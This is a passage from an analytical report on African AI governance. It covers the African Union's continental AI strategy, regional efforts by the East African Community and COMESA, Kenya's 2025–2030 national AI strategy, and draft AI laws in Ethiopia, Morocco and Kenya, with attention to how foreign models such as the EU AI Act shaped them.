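In May the drafters wrote only that African AI governance would consider best practices in the region and globally, and by July somebody had added three foreign laws in brackets as examples. An expert who had used the three texts as models would have mentioned them from the start, and would have known that Canada's was only a bill, which never became law, and that Britain had no such regulation. More likely, a reviewer asked for examples, or the Commission wanted to show that it was following debates abroad. The list is weak evidence of where the governance chapter came from, since nearly all of that chapter was already in place.

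The cuts are harder to interpret. Some of the deleted language, on gender and on checking AI's effects on human rights, is typical of UN agencies, so African officials may have been trimming what UNESCO's staff had contributed. If so, the AU had real control over a text that UNESCO was paying for. But the adopted strategy still has a principle on human rights, based on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, and a section on gender equality. The changes affect the strategy's emphasis more than its commitments, and there is no public account of who asked for them.

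### Five focus areas and fifteen action areas

The strategy's summary lists five focus areas and fifteen action areas. The main text lists six focus areas, with governance as a separate one. The table follows the main text and places each action area under the chapter that covers it.

| Focus area | Action areas |
|---|---|
| Governance | 1. AI governance and regulation, regional and national |
| Benefits | 2. AI in public services; 3. AI in priority sectors, such as farming, health and education; 4. AI in private firms; 5. Start-ups |
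| Capabilities | 6. Data and computing; 7. Information integrity and media literacy; 8. Skills; 9. Research |
| Risks | 10. Ethical principles; 11. Technical standards for safety and security |
| Investment | 12. Public and private investment |
| Cooperation | 13. Cooperation within Africa; 14. A part in global AI governance; 15. Partnerships with the rest of the world |

Only three of the fifteen areas are mainly about controlling AI. Most of the others are about getting more of it, which fits the strategy's premise that Africa's main problem is a shortage of data, computers and specialists.

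For governance they recommended a "multi-tiered" approach. The tiers have nothing to do with the EU's tiers of risk. They are layers of work for governments, which would:

- apply and amend laws they already have, on subjects such as data protection, consumer rights, competition and intellectual property;
- look for gaps, for example in the protection of gig workers, in public purchases of AI or in the approval of AI as a medical device;
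- write national strategies after open public consultation;
- assess the effects of AI systems and set up bodies to do so;
- pay for continuing African-led research on risks and on which rules work.

The strategy also calls for risk-based regulation, which is the EU's term, but its governance chapter does not list banned or high-risk uses. A government writing a risk-based law would have to find its categories somewhere else.

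Some of the proposed institutions are more distinctive. Research groups would have to apply to a regional ethics board before building new, large-scale AI systems with a significant effect on African societies. The EU AI Act has no such requirement. Each member state would keep a public register of the AI systems in use, which would list the people affected and any incidents and give a way to complain. The AU would also write ethics guidelines for African conditions and model laws that members could adapt. The model laws would be templates in the strict sense, and Smart Africa was planning one as well.

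Other parts of the strategy are specifically African. Its first principle, "Local First", is that AI built and used in Africa should deal with African problems such as food security and health care. The strategy has a separate category for "risks to African values", which covers the loss of indigenous knowledge and foreign influence on elections and sovereignty. It names Ubuntu, an ethic that puts the community before the individual, as a value that AI principles should respect. It also calls for AI in Africa to be funded mainly by African governments and companies. The chapters on partnership, however, include plans to ask foreign governments, companies and foundations for finance and technical help, and UNESCO was already providing both when the strategy was drafted.

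### Written for New York or for the member states?

Yilma and Wodajo argue that the AU wrote the strategy mainly to present a common African position to the United Nations, rather than to govern AI in Africa. The UN's members were due to adopt the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that includes AI, at the Summit of the Future in New York in September 2024.

Timing is part of the case. The first draft of the Compact came out in April 2024, the month the AU began its consultations. The Executive Council then approved the AI strategy together with an African Digital Compact, the AU's position for the same negotiations.

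The best evidence is a speech by Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chairperson of the AU Commission, which had produced the strategy. In an unusually direct statement of purpose, he told the ministers in Accra that the two texts would "serve as advocacy instruments in favour of the African Common Position". He linked them to the last stage of the UN negotiations and to African cultures, beliefs and values.

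But he was also trying to win approval, and the UN negotiations gave ministers a reason to act that month. The Council's decision was less one-sided. It asked member states first to support the implementation of both texts, then to tell their diplomats at the UN to argue for the recommendations of the African Digital Compact, and finally to take an active part in global talks on AI while promoting the continental strategy. The instruction to UN diplomats did not cover the AI strategy.

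The strategy's history also suggests it was meant for more than advocacy. The ICT ministers asked for joint work on AI in 2019, and the Council asked for an "action-oriented" strategy before the UN published its first draft. The strategy's timetable begins after the New York summit and ends in 2030. In her foreword, Abou-Zeid urged governments to "accelerate the domestication of the strategy", and the text gives member states "ultimate and critical responsibility" for doing so through national strategies. It also recommends that governments create independent bodies to enforce standards and give people redress, which would be of no use in a UN negotiation.

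But some changes in the text support Yilma and Wodajo. Between May and July the AU dropped the summary of actions and outcomes and a diagram of how the strategy was supposed to bring about change. It replaced them with a request that the Commission write a five-year implementation plan. Most of the actions in the adopted version have no deadline, no cost estimate and no named institution, all of which a plan needs but a diplomatic text can omit.

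Most likely, the UN deadline determined when the AU finished the strategy and how detailed it was, while the subject matter came from older plans for African development. Yilma and Wodajo find both aims in the text. They object that domestication seems to mean writing more strategies, with no clear route to legislation or a continental treaty. They expect governments without a common model to look to Europe, as many did when they wrote data protection laws.

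The advocacy had little visible result in New York. The Global Digital Compact's main decisions on AI were to create an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on governance, and Yilma and Wodajo found hardly any room in it for the cultural values Faki had mentioned. Africa has continued to prepare joint positions. The UN Economic Commission for Africa (ECA) lists an Addis Ababa Declaration among the results of a regional consultation to prepare for the UN's global dialogue. A director of the AU Commission and Mactar Seck, an ECA official who had contributed to the AU strategy, helped close the meeting.

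### The plan at the end of its first phase

The AU divided the strategy into two phases. In 2025 and 2026 it planned to create governance frameworks, help members write national strategies, raise money, appoint the advisory board and choose centres of excellence. It planned to review progress in 2027 and start the core projects in 2028. The first phase ends this month.

The most visible change is in the number of national strategies. In 2024 the AU counted six countries with a dedicated AI strategy (Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal), and there are now about seventeen. *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (Williams, 5 December 2026) describes several states as turning the AU's guidance into national action. Rwanda can't be an example, because its policy is older than the AU's strategy. Mauritania finished its strategy in the month of the session, and Ghana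 had started drafting in 2022. Kenya's 2025 strategy is a better candidate. Showing that the AU caused any of the others would require a national text that cites the continental strategy and includes a measure the government would not otherwise have chosen.

The strategy has had a clearer effect on the regional communities, since East African Community officials say they aligned their own strategy with it. AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap also came out on schedule for the first phase, although it had been in preparation for years.

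It is unclear how much progress the Commission has made on the bodies and events it was itself supposed to set up, such as the advisory board, the ethics board and an annual conference on AI safety and security. Smart Africa's Africa AI Council does some of the advisory board's work, but the board was also meant to do research and train policymakers.

Funding is a similar case. The AU wanted a regional fund for responsible AI, with contributions from development funds, companies and philanthropists. Nine months later the Kigali declaration announced a $60 billion fund, and in 2026 the East African Community's ministers promised one of their own. The three funds have overlapping purposes and will have to compete for the same donors, and none has a published list of contributions.

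To monitor the plan, the AU also wants a website with a continental dashboard and an African AI readiness index, which would track member states' progress on the priorities in their own strategies. Existing indices come from Oxford, Stanford and other institutions outside Africa, and governments such as Rwanda's have set targets based on them. An African index would let the AU decide what counts as progress, which could change national plans more than a list of recommendations would.

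### Windhoek: a regional statement convened by UNESCO

The oldest regional text on AI that the AU's drafters cited is the Windhoek Statement, which came from a UNESCO forum rather than a regional economic community. Seven countries agreed to the statement at the 2022 forum on AI for Southern Africa, and it makes recommendations on data, education and governance. UNESCO chose the subject, invited the participants and had adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI the year before, so the statement applied an existing global text in one region.

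The AU's 2024 strategy says AI is becoming a focus for the regional blocs, but describes only their digital strategies, which deal with infrastructure, skills and regulation. ECOWAS and SADC contributed to the strategy through three officials. The framework shared by six French-speaking West African countries came from the advocacy organisation Niyel, not from ECOWAS.

### The East African Community

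The East African Community (EAC) has gone furthest. Its eight partner states already share a customs union and a common market, and its ministers can make decisions that bind those states. The EAC's East African Science and Technology Commission (EASTECO) was responsible for the AI strategy and worked on it with the EAC Secretariat.

Germany has supported the work throughout. GIZ helps through the EAC AI Alliance, which the Community launched in March 2026. The programme builds on an earlier German-backed digital skills project. One of its first steps was to invite universities in all eight countries to apply to become national centres of a regional AI network, according to EAC Germany's *East African Community Takes a Defining Step Toward a Regional AI Network*.

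At a science conference in Kigali that ended on 1 April 2026, the East African Community's ministers adopted a Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. They promised a regional AI fund with public and private money, and systems that work in languages such as Kiswahili. Kampala Post's *EAC Countries Agree to Create Regional AI Fund, Push for Digital Sovereignty* reports that they also wanted these systems to learn from East African data, run on regional infrastructure and be accountable to local institutions. In the declaration, the ministers acknowledged support from Rwanda, Germany, AUDA-NEPAD, the AU Commission and UNESCO, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026). Germany's support is compatible with the ministers' promise of African control of AI, because the promise concerned data and computers, not advice.

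The ministers also said that the declaration was in line with the EAC's draft AI strategy, which covers 2026 to 2031. Officials from the eight countries met in Kampala in May to check the draft. Okitela's *EAC regional validation meeting discusses AI strategy implementation* reports that the EAC Secretariat and EASTECO convened the two-day workshop with GIZ's support. According to the workshop's concept note, the EAC designed the strategy to match the AU's continental strategy, the EAC's own Vision 2050 and science policy, and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. EASTECO's deputy head, Fortunate Muyambi, also told ITWeb, in *East Africa validates regional AI strategy*, that the strategy matched the AU's, and he described the workshop as a step from technical drafting to regional ownership.

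The Community's own list includes no European documents, but the EU AI Act appears in an account of the same work on EAC Germany, a website about the Community's partnership with Germany. *EAC in the Global AI Discourse* (2026) described the Act as a "benchmark" and as an opportunity for the region "to align while adapting to its own context". It also noted that GIZ was helping with policy frameworks on behalf of the German development ministry.

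This is one of the clearest signs in Africa of an attempt to produce a Brussels effect by persuasion. One web page shows the actor, the preference and the channel that Simmons and colleagues look for, but there is no sign of a condition attached to the money, so "pressure" would be too strong. Whether the attempt worked depends on the strategy's wording. If it has categories of banned and high-risk uses like the EU's, Germany's encouragement will be part of the explanation, although Kenyan or Ugandan officials could also have copied those categories without help.

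Reports differ on whether ministers have approved the strategy. According to *EAC ministers approve AI module for university students* (2026), in the Ugandan newspaper The Observer, the Sectoral Council for education, science, culture and sport adopted it at a meeting in Kampala from 27 to 31 October 2026. The May workshop was supposed to send the text to this council. But two weeks later, Whitehead's *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (2026) described a draft that was still before ministers. The Observer is probably right about October, since its account is more detailed and names the meeting. Both reports would be correct if the full Council of Ministers still had to confirm the decision. That Council met in Kampala in late November, but allAfrica's *Somalia Participates in 48th Ordinary Meeting of EAC Council of Ministers* (2026) lists only general agenda items,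 such as finance and the follow-up of earlier decisions.

The October meeting also produced measures that are easier to carry out than a strategy. The ministers approved an introductory AI course for undergraduates in every subject and asked partner states to consider adding it to degree programmes. They also approved the university network that the Alliance had advertised in March and three texts for teacher training, on curricula, institutional policy and codes of conduct, and ordered standards for certifying AI in Kiswahili. As education ministers, they control universities and schools but have little authority over banks, telecoms companies or the police, so the strategy's rules for those users of AI will need the support of other ministries.

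### COMESA and the problem of overlapping blocs

COMESA, which has 21 member states, started later and has a similar aim. In July 2026 it began consultations on national AI strategies, which a COMESA official said were meant to "harmonise policies, standards and regulations" among its members (Whitehead, 2026, *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States*). The consultations started with Kenya and Zambia. Both already had a strategy, so COMESA probably wanted to align existing plans, or learn from them, before advising governments that had none.

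Waitathu reports in *Comesa member States moot harmonised AI framework* that COMESA is writing frameworks to help its members develop and use AI safely. The newspaper tagged the article "World Bank" and "IDEA Programme", a Bank programme for digital access in eastern and southern Africa. These keywords are weak evidence that the Bank is paying for some of the work. If it is, each of the three main regional efforts has a different outside partner: UNESCO for the AU, Germany for the East African Community and the World Bank for COMESA.

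Kenya belongs to the AU, the EAC and COMESA. Its officials have to consider the AU's and the EAC's strategies, whatever COMESA produces, and the Smart Africa template if the alliance publishes one. None of these texts has the force of a treaty, so Kenya can choose among them where they differ. Several regional models could give a government more freedom than a single one would, if it has enough specialists to compare them. A government with few specialists is more likely to follow the organisation that sends experts and pays for workshops.

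## Kenya: the strategy for 2025–2030

Kenya started drafting its AI strategy in April 2024, the month the African Union (AU) began consulting on a continental one. Kenya published its strategy in March 2025, eight months after the AU adopted its own. Germany and the European Union paid for the work on Kenya's strategy and an international data network ran the project, but the lead consultant was a professor at the University of Nairobi. The $1.1 billion figure often repeated as the strategy's budget began as an estimate of what the plan would cost.

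### From the first meeting to the launch

A Kenyan government task force reported on blockchain and AI in 2019, and the country's digital master plan for 2022–2032 called for a national AI strategy. Work on the strategy began on 8 April 2024, when the ICT ministry and GIZ, with support from Germany's development ministry (BMZ) and the EU, gathered about 70 people from government, companies, universities and civil society in Nairobi. According to Digital Watch's *Kenya launches project to develop National AI Strategy*, participants looked for gaps in Kenya's AI sector, set priorities and discussed who else should take part.

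*Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), by Kenya's Ministry of ICT, describes the next steps. Participants at three large workshops agreed on a roadmap and elected a smaller working group, which met four times in person and twice online. The project team interviewed officials and donors, held focus groups and town hall meetings, and ran an online survey that drew answers from 17 of the 47 counties. In January 2025 the ministry released a draft for public validation, *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025–2030* (2025). It also presented the strategy at two workshops, one for public bodies and one for people working on AI. The ministry reported that those present were "largely in agreement", but it did not list the comments or say what it had changed in response.

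All this took less than a year, much less time than GIZ's own staff recommend, and the published text shows signs of haste. Placeholder Latin text remains above several chapter titles, and the section on skills contains a drafter's note asking a colleague to expand a definition. The acknowledgements thank the Cabinet Secretary for "her support", although William Kabogo, a man, held the post and signed the foreword, probably because somebody wrote that page for a predecessor.

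### Who held the pen

The annex lists seven technical experts. Timothy Waema of the University of Nairobi was the lead consultant. Three others worked for the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, the network that ran the project. The other three came from Kenyan organisations, including CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. These seven most likely wrote the text, because the ministry describes a "strategy formulation team" that the working group advised, though it does not attribute chapters to individuals. Kenya thus left more of the writing to local specialists than Rwanda or Ghana did.

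Besides providing money, GIZ had four of the 24 seats in the working group, one more than the ICT ministry. Microsoft, the Tony Blair Institute, the phone company Safaricom and the defence ministry also had members. The ICT ministry had firmer control of the steering committee, where it held seven of the eight seats. A representative of FAIR Forward held the eighth.

In the acknowledgements, Principal Secretary John Tanui thanked BMZ and the EU, whose support came through a GIZ-run centre, as well as Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. He credited them with improving the ministry's understanding of "global best practices". The strategy gives no amounts for this support. According to a note on the last page, the ministry is solely responsible for the contents.

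The drafters also mapped the groups with a stake in the strategy, and defined influence as the ability to "sanction or reward" it. Aid agencies scored high on both interest and influence, so the drafters concluded that these agencies "must be involved". The drafters advised involving citizens "periodically" and keeping regulators, such as the data protection commissioner, informed. The map shows that the drafters thought aid agencies could reward or punish the strategy, but it is not evidence that any agency threatened to.

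Much of what the public knows about the drafting comes from organisations that took part and had little reason to dwell on disagreements. *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, for example, is by CIPIT, the centre that supplied the legal expert. *Kenya launches National AI Strategy*, by the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, praises the consultation that the network organised.

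More than 500 people attended the strategy's launch in Nairobi on 27 March 2025, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*. Alexander Fierley, Germany's deputy ambassador, told them that if Kenya and Germany combined their interests in AI regulation, "this can be a win-win situation for both countries" (Kimani 2025, *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*). His remark was unusually open in acknowledging that a funder had its own interests in Kenya's rules.

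### Three pillars and four enablers

The ministry wants Kenya to lead the region in AI research and to sell AI abroad. Its plan has three pillars and four supporting themes called enablers.

| Theme | Role | Examples of projects | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Pillar | Three AI-capable data centres and a chip factory within five years | Number of data centres that meet a technical standard; number of chips made |
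| Data | Pillar | National data policy; tighter rules on storing data in Kenya | Share of local data that meets "standards of sovereignty" |
| Research and innovation | Pillar | Small models for local problems; resources for 500 start-ups | Number of AI start-ups and of models developed in Kenya |
| Talent | Enabler | AI lessons in schools; easier visas for foreign specialists | Number of schools that teach AI skills |
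| Governance | Enabler | National AI policy; safety standards; an AI risk and safety institute | Number of policies and laws |
| Investment | Enabler | Innovation fund; special economic zones | Private and foreign investment in dollars |
| Ethics, equity and inclusion | Enabler | Compulsory ethical impact assessments for public-sector AI; a complaints channel | Fewer reports of harmful AI; share of women in AI |

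Most indicators have no starting figure and no target, so the government could report progress on almost any of them. The ministry is responsible for the whole plan, but few projects have a named body in charge, and none has a cost estimate. Some depend on bodies that did not exist yet. One AI task force would be part of a proposed data governance committee, and another would be part of a proposed cybersecurity centre.

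The ministry planned to start with soft rules and regulatory sandboxes and to write an AI act later, "as AI matures in Kenya". At the launch, Kabogo promised to send Parliament an AI bill within four months. Kenya already belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes, so the proposed institute also had a diplomatic use.

### The $1.1 billion that nobody had voted

On launch day, Kimani reported that the government "requires at least" 152 billion shillings to carry out the strategy by 2030, half of it for digital infrastructure. In *Kenya unveils Ksh 152B AI development plan*, written for the public broadcaster, Owili and Aoko linked the figure to Kabogo's speech. The published strategy contains no costing, so the calculation behind the figure is unknown.

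Other publications soon gave the figure a different meaning. Some months after the launch, CIPIT wrote in *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan* that the government had "fully committed" to the strategy by allocating $1.19 billion, and cited an ITWeb Africa article about training for public servants. In October, *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) linked to CIPIT's footnote and described a $1.1 billion budget, one of the largest for AI in Africa. It gave Kenya 19 points out of 24, just behind Egypt and Ethiopia, citing the budget as one reason.

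None of the sources in this chain cites a vote in Parliament or a line in the national budget, so the evidence supports at most an estimate of need. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* more carefully describes the cost as a financing challenge that the government has yet to resolve. By contrast, Onunwa and Shehu's entry on Ethiopia reports an actual allocation of 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million) to the state AI institute in the July 2025 federal budget.

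The Kenyan government may never have intended to pay the whole sum itself. The ministry planned to attract pension funds, venture capital and foreign investors, and to finance its innovation fund from existing research money.

### Foreign models in the text

The drafters began by reviewing other countries' strategies and laws. They summarised three African plans, those of Egypt, Rwanda and Mauritius, though Mauritius's government had already shelved its 2018 strategy. Kenya's pillars and enablers resemble Egypt's four pillars and four enablers. The drafters knew of Egypt's arrangement because they described it, but consultants use the same arrangement everywhere, so the resemblance may not come from Egypt. Kenya also made data and infrastructure pillars, whereas Egypt had treated them as enablers.

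UNESCO's influence is easier to establish. The strategy includes a table of findings from UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, among them a lack of AI-specific rules, too few women in the field and too little investment in research. The assessment therefore came first and fed into the strategy. The strategy also plans compulsory "ethical impact assessment" of public-sector AI, a term that is also the name of a UNESCO tool. The OECD AI Principles appear only in a list of international initiatives.

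The strategy devotes a full paragraph to the EU AI Act and sets out the Act's four tiers of risk, but Kenya's own plans have no tiers and no list of banned uses. Both documents involve "conformity assessment", but the term may not have come from the Act, since it is common among standards bodies and the Kenya Bureau of Standards had a seat in the working group. Inside Privacy's *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025-2030*, on a law firm's blog, places the strategy in a trend towards "the localization of global AI governance norms". This fairly describes the strategy's vocabulary, but Kenya had adopted few of the actual rules.

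Kenya's strategy lists "global regulatory pressure" among the country's challenges, explaining that other governments' differing approaches force Kenya to choose an existing model or design its own while staying competitive. Of the four mechanisms by which policies spread, competition fits this best, because the drafters worried about Kenya's place in the market and not about a donor's conditions.

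They called the AU's strategy a "template" that governments without AI rules could adapt quickly. Their summary covers industry codes, certification bodies and national AI councils, but leaves out two of the strategy's most distinctive proposals, the public registers of AI systems and the regional ethics board. They may have relied on someone else's account of the strategy.

### Eight principles as a test of borrowing

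The strategy sets out its guiding principles on one page. Four use standard international vocabulary: inclusivity and non-discrimination, transparency and accountability, ethical and responsible AI, and environmental sustainability. Two more, on public participation and preserving culture, are close to themes in UNESCO's Recommendation. The overlap is limited to single words and themes. Unlike the Charter of Egypt's Council, the page has no long sentences copied from UNESCO or the OECD.

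The seventh principle, "local first approach", has almost the same name as the AU's first principle, "Local First". The phrase is common in development work, but the drafters had the AU's strategy in mind, so they probably took it from there. The AU was referring to local problems, though, while Kenya's ministry wanted to give priority to "local talent, resources, and solutions", meaning Kenyan suppliers. The ministry followed this with a plan to revise public purchasing rules in favour of Kenyan AI products.

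The eighth principle, "economic benefit and self-sufficiency", sets the goal of making Kenya a net exporter of AI technologies and services. It has no equivalent among the OECD's or UNESCO's principles, so the drafters wrote it themselves, though they took most of their ethical principles from abroad.

### Languages, data labelling and foreign technology

The first AI uses the government chose depend on Kenyan languages. They include a chatbot on pregnancy and childbirth in local dialects, audio farming advice in local languages, and multilingual assistants for public services. Kenya has more than sixty native languages, and foreign companies have little commercial reason to serve most of them, so this part of the plan addresses a local need that an imported template would not have covered in such detail.

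The state's own website still has far to go. Amol and Wanzare (2026), in *AI for eGovernance*, examined eCitizen, the portal for more than 22,000 public services. Its main content is in English, and Swahili usually appears only in page headings. They also interviewed six people and held a discussion with eleven more, mostly young users. A tax support officer told them that more than half of the traffic on the tax system came from cyber cafés, where attendants explain the rules and sometimes get them wrong. The seventeen participants were a convenience sample, so their accounts can't represent the country, but anyone can check the website's language.

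The ministry is inconsistent about data labelling, the tagging of text and images used to train AI models. It lists young Kenyans who label data for companies such as Sama among the country's strengths, but it also reports interviewees' complaint that many Kenyans in AI remain stuck in "bottom-of-pyramid" jobs of this kind. One project covers labelling, but it aims to reduce bias in the data. No project mentions the workers' pay or conditions, though a planned review of employment law might help them.

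The strategy uses stronger language about dependence than most African strategies do. It records fears of "data colonialism" and warns that storing Kenyan data in foreign data centres exposes the country to exploitation, outside manipulation and threats to national security. It notes that big technology companies take opportunities from small Kenyan firms, and that a few foreign suppliers control the market for advanced chips. It also criticises how Kenyan AI is funded, saying that heavy reliance on international organisations and private companies may limit its autonomy. Germany and the EU funded the drafting, so the inclusion of this criticism suggests that they did not censor the text.

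Yet the same drafters counted investment by Microsoft, Google, Meta, Huawei and Nvidia as a strength, along with a $1 billion commitment from Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. They also proposed partnerships with global technology companies to fight disinformation. The chip factory is the most ambitious answer to dependence but the least credible, because it has a five-year deadline and no cost estimate, site or partner. Rules on data storage and preferences for local suppliers are cheaper, and the government could introduce them without foreign help.

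### The OECD in Nairobi

The OECD has been involved in Kenya more regularly since the strategy's launch. On 10 and 11 March 2026, Kenya's ICT ministry co-hosted the OECD's Nairobi workshop for twelve African governments. Officials compared their difficulties at a roundtable, then discussed farming, language models and regulation. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, which had already supported Kenya's strategy, helped fund the workshop alongside the French development agency.

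OECD staff turned the discussion into a case study for the OECD AI Policy Toolkit, a collection of practical guidance that is still in preparation. The OECD had issued a scoping note for the toolkit in 2025. The staff select lessons from the problems African officials describe, and the toolkit will return those lessons to governments as advice on policies "aligned with the OECD AI Principles". The officials in Nairobi could therefore influence the advice, but not the principles behind it.

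The lessons are mostly cautious. Governments should use existing laws on data and consumer protection before writing new ones, apply stricter rules to riskier uses, test products in sandboxes and meet regularly to compare results. The case study rarely attributes a point to a particular country, so readers can't tell whether an African official or the OECD suggested risk-based regulation. The question of how to govern AI systems that companies develop and run abroad does seem to have come from participants. The staff wrote that governments have few options, such as taxing revenue earned locally or setting conditions for market access.

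A year before the workshop, Kenya had already decided to begin with soft rules, so it can't have learned that from the OECD in Nairobi. There is more evidence of a closer working relationship. On 23 April 2026, six weeks after the workshop, Kenya's contact point added the strategy to the OECD's policy database (OECD, 2026), though the OECD may have been asking all participants for their documents.

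Germany's BMZ, which had helped pay for Kenya's strategy, also helped write the newer Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI of June 2025. It led the consultations with UNDP. In *Harnessing AI responsibly*, an article for the Kenyan institute CIPIT, Makau (2025) called national strategies aspirational and, by contrast, praised the Declaration for demanding risk assessment and clear accountability.

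### What the government has done before the 2027 election

Kenya's clearest achievement so far is in training. CIPIT describes a programme to teach AI skills to 100,000 public servants, and a regional centre whose board Tanui co-chairs. Kenya plans to share the training model with 37 other African countries, so it would supply methods as well as receive them. In *Kenya National AI Strategy*, the Global Partnership also recommended the strategy itself as "a valuable example for other countries".

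But the government had announced the training on 6 March 2025, three weeks before it launched the strategy. Konza Technopolis, the planned smart city that CIPIT also counts as progress, predates both. Other projects have foreign sponsors. Onunwa and Shehu list AI training for 3,000 young people through Google's charity and a British-Kenyan fund for safe and inclusive AI. They found no clear system for reporting results.

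The strategy's most expensive items are the three data centres, the chip factory and the innovation fund, and little has been reported publicly about them since late 2025. *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030*, a July 2025 paper for the University of Cape Town, still named the lack of responsive rules as an obstacle to AI use in Kenya.

Kenyans elect a president and parliament in August 2027, more than three years before the strategy ends. The strategy is not binding, so a new government could drop it without a vote. The ministry chose its priority sectors to fit both President William Ruto's economic programme, the Bottom-up Economic Transformation Agenda, and Vision 2030, a national plan that has outlasted earlier presidents. Projects included in Vision 2030 have a better chance of surviving a change of government.

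The election campaign will also test the ministry's promises on disinformation. People at every town hall meeting raised AI's risks to their well-being, including false information, and the strategy includes a public awareness campaign and agreements with global technology companies. Neither measure is among the activities that CIPIT, or Onunwa and Shehu, recorded in 2025. The ministry has eight months to put them in place before the vote.

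## Draft AI laws in Ethiopia, Morocco and Kenya

Kenya's ICT minister promised Parliament an AI bill by July 2025, but the bill that reached Parliament in 2026 came from a senator, and a Senate committee has advised against passing it. Ethiopia and Morocco also have drafts, but neither is law. All three drafts grade AI systems by risk, as the EU AI Act does.

Bills show more clearly than strategies whether a country has copied the EU, because they define terms, assign duties and set penalties that readers can compare with the EU's text. Kenya's drafters took some definitions from the EU almost word for word, but they modelled the regulator on a Kenyan one and added duties that the EU does not impose.

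| | Ethiopia | Morocco | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Proclamation | Law Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence (No. 396) | Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 |
| Origin | Ethiopian AI Institute | House of Representatives | Senator Karen Nyamu |
| Date | 2025 | 31 December 2024 | 19 February 2026 |
| Regulator | The Institute itself | A new AI authority | A new AI Commissioner |
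| Penalties | Criminal sanctions | Unclear | Fines and up to two years in prison |
| Stage in December 2026 | Draft | Not passed | Committee advice not to proceed |

### Ethiopia: a regulator with products of its own

Yilma and Wodajo describe Ethiopia's 2025 draft AI proclamation (the Ethiopian term for a federal statute) as largely similar in approach to the EU AI Act. Kinfe Yilma, a law lecturer at Leeds, has also met the AI Institute's legal director to give feedback on the draft, according to the University of Leeds' *Dr Kinfe Yilma visits Addis Ababa to address the governance of AI*.

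The Ethiopian draft's risk-based rules, including its bans, are in Articles 5 to 8. The EU AI Act also has its bans in Article 5, and its rules on high-risk systems begin in Article 6. The matching numbers are weak evidence of copying, since a bill that opens with a title, definitions and scope would reach its main rules at about that point. Yilma and Wodajo don't list the systems that Ethiopia would ban. The most useful ban to look for would be the EU's ban on police use of live facial recognition in public, which has exceptions, because the Institute's legal duties include helping law enforcement with crimes that involve AI.

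Article 14 of the Ethiopian draft sets criminal sanctions. The EU Act relies mainly on administrative fines, but it lets member states add other penalties. Ireland's bill for enforcing the Act includes criminal penalties, according to the Oireachtas' *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), a briefing for Irish legislators. Ethiopia's criminal sanctions are therefore not necessarily a departure from the EU model.

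Ethiopia's drafters seem to have departed from the EU model in their choice of regulator. Article 11 defines the regulatory powers of the Ethiopian AI Institute. Under a 2022 regulation, the Institute was already responsible for developing and marketing AI products, drafting AI laws and regulating private companies' research. In November 2025 Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed praised it for its patented technology for detecting breast cancer, according to the state news agency ENA's *Ethiopian AI Institute Becoming Africa’s Most Visible, Influential Institute, PM Abiy Says* (2025). The EU generally classifies medical AI of this kind as high-risk. If Ethiopia does the same, the Institute could end up checking its own product. Private companies might also have to open their systems to an inspector that sells competing ones.

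The EU requires national supervisors to act independently and impartially. Spain's draft law divides supervision between notifying authorities, which oversee the bodies that certify AI systems, and market surveillance authorities. Existing product regulators remain responsible for AI in the products they regulate, according to DLA Piper's *Spain Government Approves the Draft Organic Law* (2026).

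The argument for Ethiopia's arrangement is that the country has few AI specialists and a new regulator would probably have to hire them from the Institute. The government could reduce the conflict of interest by having the health ministry approve the Institute's medical products. Until Parliament passes an AI law, AI comes under the national AI policy and general statutes such as the 2024 data protection law and the 2016 computer crime law (University of Oxford, *Ethiopia's Emerging AI in Criminal Justice*).

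### Morocco: three proposals in nineteen months

In April 2024 the Moroccan Labor Union's opposition group in the upper house submitted a bill against harmful and illegal uses of AI. The bill would have created a national AI agency, according to Morocco World News' *Morocco Proposes Establishment of National Agency for AI Governance* (2024). The EU had approved its AI Act weeks earlier.

Bill No. 396, introduced in the lower house that December, is closer to the EU AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Law Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence (No. 396)*, it sorts AI systems into low, limited, high and unacceptable risk and sets duties for "developers" and "implementers". The EU Act calls these "providers" and "deployers", though the difference may come from translation. The bill also contains data protection rules and provisions on an AI authority.

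The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, names Morocco in *Parliamentary actions AI policy* as one of the countries whose legislation the EU's risk-based approach has influenced. The bill's four risk tiers support that view. The EU is also Morocco's largest trading partner, so the bill fits Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction about which governments would follow the EU AI Act.

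Morocco's government is working on a different law, a framework called "Digital X.0". Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, the minister for digital transition, had presented it, and the government's legal secretariat was reviewing it in November 2025 (Njoya, 2025, *Morocco Drafts Landmark Law to Govern AI, Data, and Digital Identity*). The minister said it would cover data sharing between public bodies, digital identities, cybersecurity and the use of AI in public services, according to Biometric Update's *Morocco prepares new legislation to accelerate digital transformation*. These subjects concern running a digital state more than controlling AI companies, so a government that prefers this law may have little interest in the EU's risk tiers.

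### Kenya: European definitions, a Kenyan regulator

Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator from President Ruto's party, sponsored Kenya's AI bill. One of its aims is to align Kenya with global standards, including the EU AI Act, according to The Standard's *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) describes the bill as "borrowing heavily" from the Act.

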